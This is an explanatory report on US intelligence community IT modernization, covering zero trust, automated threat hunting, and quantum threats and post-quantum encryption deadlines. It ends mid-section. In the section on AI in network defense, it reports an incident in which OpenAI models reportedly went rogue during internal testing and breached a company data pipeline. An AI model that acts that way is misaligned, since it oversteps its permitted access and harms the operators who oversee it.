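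A steering committee with officials from all 18 elements guides the work, according to Federal News Network. The elements also use a common maturity model. In GovCIO Media's *Intel CIOs Tout Zero Trust Efforts for Cyber Defenses*, the CIA's deputy chief information officer, Ryon Klotz, described the model as a way to compare agencies and decide where to invest. ODNI therefore probably has a score for each agency, though it may never publish them.

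ODNI does not appear to have explained whether its 2026 strategy replaces or revises the 2023–2028 one. If the new strategy changed the stages or dates, the targets below are outdated.

| Plan | Where it applies | Targets | Published detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC strategy, 2023–2028 | The 18 elements | Basic by September 30, 2025; intermediate by September 30, 2027; advanced pilots tentatively from September 30, 2029 | Names and dates of stages |
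| Department of War plan | Unclassified and Secret networks | 91 outcomes by the end of fiscal 2027; 61 more by fiscal 2032 | Number of outcomes and a definition of the minimum level |
| Civilian agencies' plans | Each agency's own systems | Agencies follow White House and technical guidance | An outside review of 22 agencies' plans |

The figures for the Department of War come from DefenseScoop's *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026* (2025). The department's first deadline, the end of fiscal 2027, is the same day as the IC's intermediate one. That helps agencies such as the DIA and the NSA, which belong to both. But the 91 outcomes are only the department's minimum, and a department official said that national security systems might need the advanced level. Intelligence systems are national security systems, so meeting the 2027 deadline may not be enough for them.

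In November 2026, less than 11 months before the deadline, the department still had basic work to do. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the military's networks, was looking for a company to build a prototype of a department-wide system for managing identities and access. *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that DISA called such a system the "critical first layer" of zero trust. The chief information officer of one defense agency also described uneven progress, telling an audience that "not everybody moved out at the same rate", according to MeriTalk.

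Civilian agencies offer the best public example of outside checking. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed 22 of them in *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance as They Refine Zero Trust* (2026). By August 2026, only five had fully addressed the guidance GAO selected. Officials at the others cited reasons including shortages of staff and money. GAO told at least four departments, including Agriculture and Energy, to finish identifying the "actors" (people and programs) that use their systems. An agency can't check every request properly without that list.

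GAO assessed agencies' plans, not how well their systems resist attack, and its review did not cover the IC. But it named each agency and described its gaps without revealing the layout of any agency's network. ODNI could probably release a similar summary for the IC, perhaps without naming the agencies.

### A reported breach of a zero trust system

Intruders reportedly broke into Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform, despite its zero trust design. Contractors found the breach in 2026 while fixing a software flaw, according to Bernstein (2026), in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust deadline*. One source said the intruders had used a flaw to reach the control plane, the part of a cloud that manages the rest. The Department of War has not officially confirmed the attack. An official complained that the reports relied on leaked information, but that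 does not amount to a denial.

If the source is right, an intruder's route into a system matters more than the system's label. An intruder who controls the control plane may be able to create accounts or change the rules, and later checks would then approve the intruder's requests. The components that enforce zero trust therefore need the strongest protection.

John Kindervag, who created the zero trust model, told Bernstein that when such a system fails, "it's a policy failure in some part of the process". He was not referring specifically to Cloud One. A badly written rule can defeat good equipment, but if every breach is blamed on policy, no breach can be evidence against the model. A fairer test is whether intruders get less from zero trust systems than from older ones, and the reports on Cloud One do not show whether they do.

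Hackers breached a system at the CIA and ODNI for analyzing open sources, such as news, commercial data and satellite images. According to a source in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026), the exposure was limited. But a manager at the security firm Huntress pointed out that a spy who can see what analysts search for learns what the US government wants to know. Zero trust logs hold the same kind of information, so agencies have to guard them as closely as the documents themselves.

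### The Cyber Strategy for America

The White House released President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America on March 6, 2026. Its six pillars cover confronting adversaries, simplifying regulation, modernizing federal networks, protecting critical infrastructure, leading in new technologies and training a cyber workforce.

The third pillar, which ODNI cited, promises to improve the "modernization, defensibility, and resilience" of federal systems (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive). It calls for zero trust, cloud computing, AI-powered security tools and quantum-resistant encryption. *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, adds more threat hunting to that list. Everything on the list except the quantum-resistant encryption matches something in ODNI's March release.

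The match is easy to achieve because the strategy is so general. It has four pages of text, and the White House (2026) left the action and resources to later policies. The Congressional Research Service found no sign of the promised action plan when the strategy came out, and noted that Trump had rescinded some of Biden's earlier efforts toward the same goals. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called the strategy "impressively underachieving". Frank Cilluffo, who directs a cybersecurity institute at Auburn University, welcomed it as important policy direction. Both reactions appear in Johnson's *New White House cyber strategy calls for aggressively confronting adversaries*, which ran in a publication of Cilluffo's institute. The strategy's priorities are clear enough, but an agency could not use them to work out what to finish by when.

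One of ODNI's results, the order to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to "proactively combat" foreign cyberattackers, fits the first pillar better than the third. Network defenders mainly want to know what an intruder did and how to remove it, while counterintelligence officers also want to know which service sent the intruder, what it was after and whether it is trying to recruit people at the same agency. If hackers steal a list of engineers, for example, the center could warn those engineers to expect suspicious job offers.

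ODNI described the center's new role in one sentence and did not explain whether "combat" means better warnings, more investigations or helping other agencies disrupt hackers abroad. The center mostly coordinates counterintelligence, so it would probably rely on the FBI, the NSA or the military for operations against hackers.

### How automated threat hunting works

If an intruder takes over the DIA analyst's account and computer, many of the intruder's requests will pass the zero trust checks because they come from a real account on an approved device. Threat hunters have to notice that someone other than the analyst is using the account.

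Automated threat hunting starts with collecting records of logins, connections, running programs and requests for data. The logs from zero trust checks are especially useful because they record refusals as well as approvals. Software then builds a model of normal behavior. For one analyst, normal might be opening about 30 reports a day, nearly all on missiles and during office hours.

The software then flags departures from that pattern. For example, the account requests 400 reports at 3 a.m., and the system refuses most of them. An investigator checks whether the analyst was working a night shift during a crisis, then looks for new programs on her computer. If the activity was hostile, responders end the session, isolate the computer, preserve the evidence and look for the same signs elsewhere.

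A patient intruder could stay within the normal pattern by opening 31 reports a day. If an intruder arrived before the software learned what was normal, the software might learn the intruder's activity as normal too. Hunters therefore also look for known attack techniques and follow up on tips from other agencies.

In the IC, many of those tips pass through the Security Coordination Center, which ODNI and the DIA run jointly. It collects signs of malicious activity and sends them to all the elements' security teams. ODNI's roadmap called for combining alerts from individual computers with threat intelligence, scans for weaknesses and the records behind security authorizations. If the NSA finds a hostile program on Monday, the DIA should be able to search its own machines for it the same day. Under the roadmap, detection and real-time alerts would not cover the whole IC until fiscal 2028,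 so ODNI's first-year expansion was probably a step toward that system.

### Ten thousand false alarms

Threat hunters often have less trouble finding suspicious events than finding time to check them. Suppose a network records 10 million events a day, 100 of them malicious, and a detector catches 99 percent of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. Hunters would receive about 10,000 false alerts a day along with 99 real ones.

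True alerts: 100 × 0.99 = 99

False alerts: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

As in the DECIPHER example, fewer than 1 in 100 alerts are real. At 10 minutes an alert, checking them all would take about 1,680 hours a day, which would require about 210 people working eight-hour shifts.

A more sensitive detector would hardly help, because even perfect detection would add only one true alert. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.01 percent would remove about 9,000 false alerts.

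Grouping the alerts by computer can help even more. If the network has 50,000 computers and the 99 true alerts come from one intruder on three of them, those three would average 33 alerts each, while the false alarms would average one for every five computers. Hunters who started with the computers that had the most alerts would probably find the intruder quickly. Grouping works less well on real networks, because some busy servers set off false alarms all day and a careful intruder may produce only a few alerts a month.

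The scale of the example is realistic. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which hunts for threats on civilian federal networks, said it blocked more than 2.6 billion malicious connections there in 2025, or about 7 million a day. It also triaged over 30,000 incidents across the government, about 80 a day, according to the Federal News Network commentary *The cyber strategy for America* (2026). These figures show how much work software already has to do, but give little indication of how well it does it, because CISA could not count the attacks it missed.

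### What AI adds

Ordinary software can collect logs and apply fixed rules. Machine learning can build a model of normal behavior, and newer language models can do some of the investigator's work. If a new program appeared on an analyst's computer, for example, a language model could look up her shift, read the computer's history, compare the program with known ones and write a short explanation for a person to check.

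Suppose such a model reviews the 10,099 alerts, correctly dismisses 95 percent of the false ones and keeps 95 percent of the true ones. That would leave about 594 alerts, which 12 people could check in a day, but five more malicious events would be missed. This tradeoff is worthwhile if other alerts reveal the intruder behind those five events, but not if the five are the only trace of a second intruder.

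The officials who promoted AI for network defense in 2026 gave reasons for using it more often than they reported results. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wanted to use the department's cyber staff "in a much more effective way" (Graham, 2026, *'We have to throw technology at the cyber problem,' Pentagon CIO says*). In *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026), Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, the head of DISA, argued that the military must defend its networks "agentically", with AI that takes actions itself, or fall behind attackers who use AI. He also called a recent incident at the AI company Hugging Face "eye-opening". OpenAI models had reportedly gone rogue during internal testing and breached one of the company's data pipelines.

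The incident supports Stanton's concern about fast attacks, but it doesn't show that AI defenders would have stopped it. Stanton also told Harper's conference audience to imagine the knock-on effects of an automatic configuration change on their own networks, and said the military had to standardize its systems before it could automate safely. He warned that zero trust equipment is hard to operate without proper training. Starks has reported a growing consensus that efforts to patch flaws discovered by AI contributed to technology outages in 2026.

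In the false-alarm example, software that disconnected a user after every alert would cut off harmless activity about 10,000 times a day. An agency could sensibly automate mild, reversible steps, such as asking the user to log in again, but require a person's approval before shutting down a server that analysts need during a crisis.

ODNI did not say how much of its own threat hunting uses AI, so the new automation could be advanced AI or mostly ordinary scripts that search for known signs of an attack.

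### How to measure a "dramatic" improvement

ODNI wrote, without giving figures, that automation was "dramatically increasing speed and effectiveness of detection and response".

Better threat hunting can increase the average time between an intruder's arrival and discovery, which is the obvious measure of speed. Suppose an agency used to find 10 intrusions a year after an average of 20 days. With new tools, it finds those 10 just as quickly, along with two that had been hidden for 400 days each. The average rises to 83 days, although the agency is safer.

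Planned attacks by red teams (friendly testers) avoid this problem because the testers know how many attacks there were and when each began. ODNI could compare the share of test attacks that defenders found, the median time to find and contain them, and the number of false alarms per investigator. It would need similar attacks on the same networks before and after the new automation, and it should state what share of the IC's networks the tests covered.

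The IC already has some of the means to do this. The DIA inspects the security of agencies that connect to the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, the main Top Secret network, and its inspections can include red teams, according to GovCIO Media. ODNI has good reason to hide which attacks succeeded and where. But disclosing that the median time to find test intruders had fallen from, say, 10 days to two would reveal little to a foreign spy, and it would let Congress and the public judge whether "dramatically" was accurate.

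## Quantum computing and the threat to encryption

Zero trust rules can stop the wrong person from opening a report, but encryption has to protect the data if a spy taps a cable and copies it on its way to the right person. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use. A foreign intelligence service could then read messages it had copied years earlier, and threat hunters would find no trace of this in their logs.

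### What ODNI has done about quantum computing

Host wrote in August 2026 that ODNI "is prioritizing IC work with quantum computing", citing the IC's annual assessment of foreign threats. The assessment is weak evidence for that, because it has three paragraphs on quantum computing in more than 30 pages, and they do not mention any quantum program at ODNI or another US intelligence agency. In those paragraphs, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) warned that early developers will gain an "extraordinary technological advantage", and that a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), one able to break today's public-key encryption, would threaten financial, health and government data. No country had built a CRQC, and the timing was "unclear".

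Gabbard mentioned quantum computers in only one sentence when she presented the assessment to the Senate on March 18, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). Eight days later, ODNI left them out of its list of modernization results.

The IC funded at least two quantum computing programs through IARPA before the modernization effort began. LogiQ, which started in 2016, paid teams to combine several unreliable qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, into one reliable qubit. A later program, Entangled Logical Qubits, aimed to link two of these reliable qubits. None of the five projects that IARPA released in April 2026 is about quantum computing, and the published intelligence budget does not show what ODNI spends on quantum research.

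Two executive orders that President Trump signed on June 22, 2026 are better evidence of a priority, though Host did not cite them. Kelley (2026), in *Trump signs 2 orders to prepare the US for a quantum future*, called them "long-awaited". One is the White House's *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026), which promotes the technology. The other is the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), which deals with encryption. Together they require the Director of National Intelligence to:

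- Help the president's science adviser update the national quantum strategy by December 19, 2026.
- Work out with the Secretary of War what larger commercial quantum computers mean for national security, including the change to new encryption. The first report is due by June 22, 2027, and further reports every year after that.
- Share expertise and equipment with a national effort to build a quantum computer for scientific research.
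- Help the FBI propose how many more people it needs to protect quantum research from foreign spies.
- Help the State Department persuade other countries to adopt American encryption standards, and help other agencies find savings, for example by buying tools together.

The two orders require ODNI to advise, coordinate and report, but neither gives it a quantum program to run or any money for one. The most useful of these duties is the yearly report on commercial machines, because agencies could use it to estimate how much time they have to replace their encryption. ODNI does not appear to have published anything on these duties by early December 2026.

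### How a quantum computer would break a key

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of both. Describing *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ weights, which is presumably why the threat assessment says qubits hold "exponentially more information than bits". That is misleading, because reading *n* qubits produces only *n* ordinary bits and destroys the weights. A quantum computer therefore can't try every possible key at once and pick out the right one. It is useful for problems where the weights of wrong answers can be made to cancel, and only a few such problems are known.

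Public-key encryption lets anyone lock a message with a published key, but only the owner's private key unlocks it. In the widely used RSA system, the public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who finds those primes can work out the private key. The product in RSA-2048 is 2,048 bits long, or about 617 decimal digits, and no known method lets ordinary computers factor it in a reasonable time.

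In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could do it. His method converts factoring into a search for the length of a repeating pattern. It works like this for the number 15:

1. Choose a number that has no factor in common with 15, such as 7.
2. Divide the powers of 7 by 15 and keep the remainders. They are 7, 4, 13, 1, then 7, 4, 13, 1 again, so the pattern has a period of 4.
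3. Halve the period and raise 7 to that power: 7² = 49.
4. Take the numbers on either side of 49, which are 48 and 50.
5. Find the greatest common divisor of each with 15. For 48 it is 3, and for 50 it is 5.

So 15 = 3 × 5. The method works because 7⁴ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15, which makes 7⁴ − 1 = 2,400 a multiple of 15. Since 2,400 is also 48 × 50, and neither 48 nor 50 is a multiple of 15, each shares a factor with 15.

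Only step 2 needs a quantum computer. Four remainders are easy to list by hand, but the period for an RSA-2048 key could be hundreds of digits long, and no ordinary computer could list that many remainders. The other steps are quick on a laptop, even for huge numbers.

To find the period for 15, the machine could put four qubits into a superposition of all the numbers from 0 to 15, raise 7 to each of those powers, and compute the remainders after division by 15, all in a single operation. It would then apply a quantum Fourier transform, which cancels every outcome except 0, 4, 8 and 12, each equally likely. Dividing a result of 4 or 12 by 16 gives 1/4 or 3/4, and the denominator is the period. A result of 8 gives 1/2, which wrongly suggests a period of 2, but an ordinary computer can reject it because 7² leaves a remainder of 4, not 1. A result of 0 gives no information about the period.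 Half the runs therefore give the period directly, and the rest have to be repeated.

Some starting numbers also fail. Modulo 15, the powers of 14 have a period of 2, so the algorithm checks the numbers on either side of 14, which are 13 and 15. Their greatest common divisors with 15 are 1 and 15, which do not reveal the factors 3 and 5. The next attempt must use a different number. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), which sets out the method in a form that a computer can check, uses a failure rate of at most one half for each attempt. At that rate, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is at least seven in eight.

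A related method breaks elliptic-curve encryption, the other main public-key system. Shor's algorithm does not break ciphers such as AES, in which both sides share one secret key. But a typical internet connection uses a public-key method to agree on the AES key, so a spy who recorded the whole exchange and broke the key agreement could read the messages that followed.

### How large the machine would have to be

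Qubits are fragile, and Shor's algorithm needs billions of operations in a row without an uncorrected error. Engineers therefore combine many physical qubits into one logical qubit that can detect and correct its own errors. *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) gives a simple calculation for RSA-2048 in which 4,096 logical qubits, each made of 729 physical qubits, require about 3 million physical qubits in total. More careful designs need far fewer.

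The standard estimates come from Google's Craig Gidney, who calculated with Martin Ekerå in 2019 that 20 million physical qubits could factor an RSA-2048 number in eight hours. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, 2026) recounts how he reduced that in 2025 to fewer than one million qubits and less than a week. Much of this reduction of at least 95 percent in qubits came from running the machine for longer. The total work fell much less, from about 6.7 million qubit-days (20 million qubits for a third of a day) to 5 million if one million qubits run for five days.

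Some newer papers reduce the estimated resources further by improving the calculation while keeping Gidney's assumptions about the hardware. Sharma and Lau noticed that the circuit looks up values in thousands of tables using the same address each time, so they made several tables share one lookup. Adding 47 logical qubits to a design with 1,403 let two tables share a lookup and cut the number of Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive operations, by about 30 percent. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used a search guided by language models to improve the same family of circuits, so AI is already helping to reduce the resources an attack would need.

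Other papers assume different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) uses error-correcting codes that fit more logical qubits into the same number of physical ones. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) uses single atoms that the machine can move, although its designs for RSA-2048 need many more than 10,000. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) uses superconducting circuits that resist one of the two main kinds of error. Most of the team work for Alice & Bob, a company that develops cat qubits.

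| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Hardware | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | Superconducting | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Superconducting | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | Superconducting, with complex wiring | Under 100,000 | About a month |
| *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, March 2026 | Movable atoms | About 67,000 or 102,000 | Depends on the design |
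| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | Same as Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | 2.7 days |

The lowest figure, for a cat-qubit machine, is almost 900 times smaller than the one from 2019, but the machine is not 900 times easier to build. Pappalardo and colleagues assume that a qubit can go about 100 years without flipping from 0 to 1 or back, and they acknowledge that even the two months needed for a smaller problem is far longer than anything measured. If a qubit lasted only an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 of them. The Pinnacle design may need to connect each qubit to ten others, compared with four in a simple flat layout, and *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that the design's codes lack efficient decoders, the programs that work out which errors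 have occurred. A larger machine with simpler parts might be easier to build than either.

Actual machines are much smaller. IBM announced a chip with 1,121 superconducting qubits in December 2023. Google's Willow chip, announced a year later, had only 105, but Google's engineers used it to show that errors became rarer as they used more physical qubits for each logical one. In 2025, physicists at Caltech held about 6,100 atoms in place as qubits, though they did not run a large calculation on them. Newer machines may be bigger, but the number of qubits is only part of the gap. Pappalardo and colleagues put the limit for a machine without error correction at thousands of operations, while an attack on RSA-2048 takes billions.

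Quantum computers may break elliptic-curve cryptography before RSA. The design with movable atoms needs only about 19,000 to 26,000 qubits to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, and Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that their machine could break one in about an hour. An agency that plans around the RSA figures alone could therefore protect its elliptic-curve systems too late.

### Harvest now, decrypt later

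A foreign intelligence service can copy encrypted traffic today, store it, and decrypt it once a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) exists. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*).

Michele Mosca, a cryptographer at the University of Waterloo in Canada, expressed the problem as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it will take to replace the old encryption, and *z* the number of years until a CRQC exists. Some data is at risk if:

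*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose an agency sends reports that could identify its informants. The reports must stay secret for 25 years, the agency needs 8 years to replace its encryption, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption (a CRQC) arrives in 15 years. The agency has a problem because 25 + 8 = 33, which is more than 15. The last report under the old encryption is sent in year 8 and must stay secret until year 33, but an adversary who copied it can read it from year 15, which is 18 years too early. An adversary who copied a report sent today can read it 10 years too early.

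With these figures, the agency would have had to finish replacing its encryption 10 years ago to avoid any exposure. It can't recover what an adversary has already copied, but it can still limit the damage. If it finished in 3 years instead of 8, its last vulnerable report would be exposed for 13 years, and everything sent in the five years it saved would be safe. The agency could leave patrol schedules that matter for only two years until last, since 2 + 8 is less than 15.

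The inequality shows when data is at risk but not how likely an adversary is to read it. The adversary must have copied the right traffic, and an early CRQC would be slow. One machine could break about 116 RSA-2048 keys a year at 3.14 days each, or about 8,500 elliptic-curve keys at an hour each. Many modern connections create a new key for every session, so the adversary would have to choose which sessions were worth breaking. An old email system that used the same RSA key for ten years would be a much better target, because breaking that key would open all the mail from that period.

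Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, don't have this problem. An adversary can't use a quantum computer in 2041 to forge a signature that somebody checked in 2026. Agencies can therefore usually wait to replace signatures until they have replaced the methods that protect secrets. Equipment that is hard to reach is an exception. If a satellite launched in 2027 will accept any software update that carries a valid old-style signature, whoever owns the first CRQC might be able to take control of it in the 2040s.

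### New encryption and its deadlines

The defense is post-quantum cryptography, which NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes as a family of algorithms designed to withstand the new capabilities of quantum computers. These algorithms run on ordinary computers. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. The most important for keeping secrets is ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a shared key. Another, ML-DSA, is used for digital signatures.

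Both depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A pair of equations illustrates the idea behind ML-KEM. If 3*a* + 5*b* = 19 and 2*a* + 7*b* = 20, algebra gives *a* = 3 and *b* = 2. If small random errors change the totals to 20 and 19, the same algebra gives about 4.1 and 1.5, which is wrong. With two unknowns, someone could easily try nearby whole numbers until they fit. But the version of ML-KEM that the NSA requires has 1,024 secret numbers, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them, with or without a quantum computer. Shor's method does not work here because there is no repeating pattern for it to find.

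The NSA sets the encryption rules for national security systems, including those of the intelligence agencies. Its approved list is the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0). The slides of Stern (2026), which the National Cryptologic Foundation published, list the main algorithms:

| Purpose | Algorithm |
|---|---|
| Encrypting data with a shared key | AES-256 |
| Agreeing on a key | ML-KEM-1024 |
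| Signing messages and documents | ML-DSA-87 |
| Signing software and firmware | LMS or XMSS |
| Producing a fixed-length fingerprint of data | SHA-384 or SHA-512 |

The older AES and SHA algorithms remain on the list because Shor's algorithm does not break them. The agencies mostly have to replace their methods for exchanging keys and creating digital signatures. This is a smaller job than replacing all their encryption, but it is still large because those functions are built into so many products.

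The deadlines depend on the kind of system.

| Date | Systems | Requirement or target |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | New purchases for national security systems | Quantum-resistant algorithms, with exceptions |
| End of fiscal 2027 | IC networks | Quantum-resistant encryption, under ODNI's 2024 roadmap |
| End of fiscal 2029 | Other IC services | The same |
| 2030 | Equipment on national security systems | Able to use quantum-resistant algorithms |
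| December 31, 2030 | Agencies' most important other systems | New methods for agreeing on keys |
| 2031 | All national security systems | Quantum-resistant |
| December 31, 2031 | Agencies' most important other systems | New methods for signatures |

The final date for national security systems is less settled than the table suggests. Stern gives 2031, but Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives 2035, which comes from a 2022 presidential memorandum. An agency that follows the NSA's more recent schedule will meet both deadlines.

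The January 2027 rule also has exceptions. The NSA allows products that have already passed certain security evaluations to remain approved "for the life of that validation", according to *The 2027 Procurement Gate* (2026). An agency could therefore still buy some older equipment after the deadline. This avoids throwing out products that work, but DiMolfetta reported that the NSA warned some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

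Trump's order on encryption set the 2030 and 2031 dates for federal systems other than national security systems, which it explicitly excluded. For those, it only requires the head of the NSA to report to the president on progress, starting by December 19, 2026. For agencies' own systems, the 2030 date applies only to agreeing on keys, and only to systems designated high-value or high-impact. Some coverage blurred these distinctions, including *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, in which Otto (2026) wrote that the order had moved the mandatory federal deadline for completing the change from 2035 to 2030. The order also calls for a proposed rule that would require certain contractors to meet NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030.

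The civilian side has moved fairly quickly since June. The Office of Management and Budget told agencies to change over in phases and submit their plans within days of the order (Kelley, 2026, *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*). NIST followed in October with a guide to putting its standards into practice (Dille, 2026, *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards*). The guide explains how agencies can deal with their most sensitive systems first (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*). By March 2027, CISA must also publish the minimum contents of a "cryptographic bill of materials", a list of the encryption inside a product that software can check automatically. This could also help the intelligence agencies find the encryption they need to replace.

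ODNI's own target for its networks is less than ten months away. It does not appear to have reported any progress toward that target.

### The warning of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up. Otto reported that the agency wants them to list where they use public-key algorithms, identify equipment they can't update, and move secure web connections to TLS 1.3, the newest version of the protocol.

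Government warnings about encryption extend beyond quantum computers. CISA, the NSA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director jointly announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affect the security of "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but pose no "immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in *Feds*, Matishak and Martin, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

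This changes the reasoning behind the deadlines. In Mosca's inequality, *z* is the time until a CRQC arrives, but an agency needs to know how soon anyone could break its encryption by any method. If AI finds a practical attack that runs on ordinary computers, the time left could be much shorter than any forecast based on qubit counts.

Anthropic also published papers that weaken the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standards replacing the old encryption. It said the method did not break either standard in practice, but that it was "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. Otto presented the NSA's advisory as a response to these papers, but Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the weaknesses behind the government's announcement were unrelated to the papers. Agencies therefore have more reason to leave the old encryption, but also a small new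 reason to be cautious about its replacement.

### How fast to move

The strongest reason to hurry is that uncertainty about when a CRQC will arrive does not make delay safe for an agency with long-lived secrets. In the example above, data must stay secret for 25 years and replacement takes 8, so the agency would be safe only if no adversary had a CRQC before 2059. Hardly anyone could be confident of that, after estimates of the qubits needed fell from 20 million to under one million in six years.

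Large technology companies have set earlier dates than the government. Google is aiming for 2029, while Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish changing their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their previous schedules. *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (Chan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Apple were among the other companies that backed the government's call to upgrade. These companies know the subject well, but updating their own software is easier than upgrading an agency's radios, satellites and sealed equipment from dozens of suppliers.

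There are good reasons to doubt the more dramatic forecasts. The threat assessment lists several unsolved problems, including how to build larger machines and better algorithms. The lowest estimates assume hardware that does not exist, and some come from companies that want to sell it. One calculation requires 22,593 very good qubits, and it could be a long time before anyone can make them. None of the papers predicts when anyone will build a machine that can break encryption.

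Pappalardo and colleagues propose a smaller test that would give some warning. Their machine would need about 6,700 cat qubits and 21 minutes to solve a 512-bit problem that ordinary computers can already solve. The result would have no intelligence value, but it would show that every part of the attack works together. If a laboratory announced it, agencies should shorten their estimates of *z*. An adversary working in secret would not announce it, so the lack of an announcement is only weak reassurance.

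Moving too fast also has risks. Engineers who replace encryption in a hurry can cut off users or make mistakes that ordinary hackers exploit long before a CRQC exists. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, urged organizations with sensitive data to speed up but recommended a "measured approach" for most users. Pappalardo and colleagues want an immediate change but recommend hybrid schemes, which combine an old and a new method so that an attacker has to break both. A hybrid would protect an agency if somebody found a flaw in ML-KEM before the first CRQC arrived, but it would make the software more complicated.

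Agencies also need to be able to change algorithms again without replacing the equipment. Chris Hickman, an executive at Keyfactor, which sells products for managing encryption, told Otto that this "crypto-agility" is now the priority. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the lattice papers support his point. An agency that builds ML-KEM permanently into its hardware could have to replace its equipment a second time.

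The intelligence agencies should adopt quantum-resistant encryption first on links that carry long-lived secrets and in new equipment that they will not be able to update. Short-lived data can wait, unless AI breaks the older encryption methods before then.

### What quantum technology could do for intelligence

An American intelligence agency with the first CRQC could also read foreign messages that it had copied and stored, subject to the same limits on speed. This gives the government a reason to build one while it urges its allies to adopt encryption that would resist it. A CRQC will become less valuable as other countries change their encryption, so it would be most useful for old messages.

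The threat assessment also predicts that quantum computers will let countries "quickly process national security information". This is more doubtful. To find one record in an unsorted list of a trillion, an ordinary computer would check about 500 billion on average, while Grover's algorithm, the best-known quantum search method, would need about 785,000 steps. But the quantum computer first has to load the records, which takes at least a trillion operations and eliminates the advantage. An agency that wants to search intercepted messages would do better with an ordinary index.

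Quantum computers are more promising where the input is small and the calculation is hard, as in simulating molecules. An agency might use one to predict how an unfamiliar chemical weapon behaves, or whether a new alloy could survive in a foreign missile. Trump's order on quantum innovation supports such research. It calls for at least one scientific quantum computer at an Energy Department facility and directs the Secretary of War to set up programs for national security uses by December 19, 2026.

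Quantum sensors are likely to be useful sooner than quantum computers, because they don't need thousands of error-corrected qubits. They measure how gravity, magnetic fields or motion affect atoms, whose properties are the same everywhere. A gravity sensor might detect a tunnel from the slightly weaker gravity above it. A sensor that tracks its own motion precisely could guide a drone when an enemy jams GPS. Better clocks would help agencies locate a radar by comparing when its signal reaches different satellites, since a timing error of one billionth of a second causes a distance error of about 30 centimeters.

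The order gave the Secretary of War until August 21, 2026 to choose at least three quantum sensor projects, with the aim of fielding them by September 30, 2028. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, expects to invest up to $200 million in quantum sensing and timing within a year. In *Agency Announcements*, a page on the government's quantum website, the Department of War presents this as a way to overcome the limits of existing surveillance sensors. Because the money and the deadline are both for military programs, military agencies such as the DIA are likely to benefit before the CIA does.

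According to The Quantum Insider's *U.S. Defense Intelligence Flags Rivals’ Growing Military Use of Quantum Tech* (2025), Russia has reportedly offered its partners space and nuclear technology, some of which could help them develop quantum sensors or navigation. If rivals field good gravity and magnetic sensors, the United States may find it harder to hide its tunnels and submarines, which post-quantum encryption cannot prevent.

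## Who runs the effort and how Congress oversees it

ODNI has had three heads since the modernization effort began. Tulsi Gabbard, who announced the first-year results in March 2026, left about three months later. An acting Director then dismissed a large share of the staff, while Congress was working on bills that would give the office more duties related to AI.

### From Gabbard to Clayton

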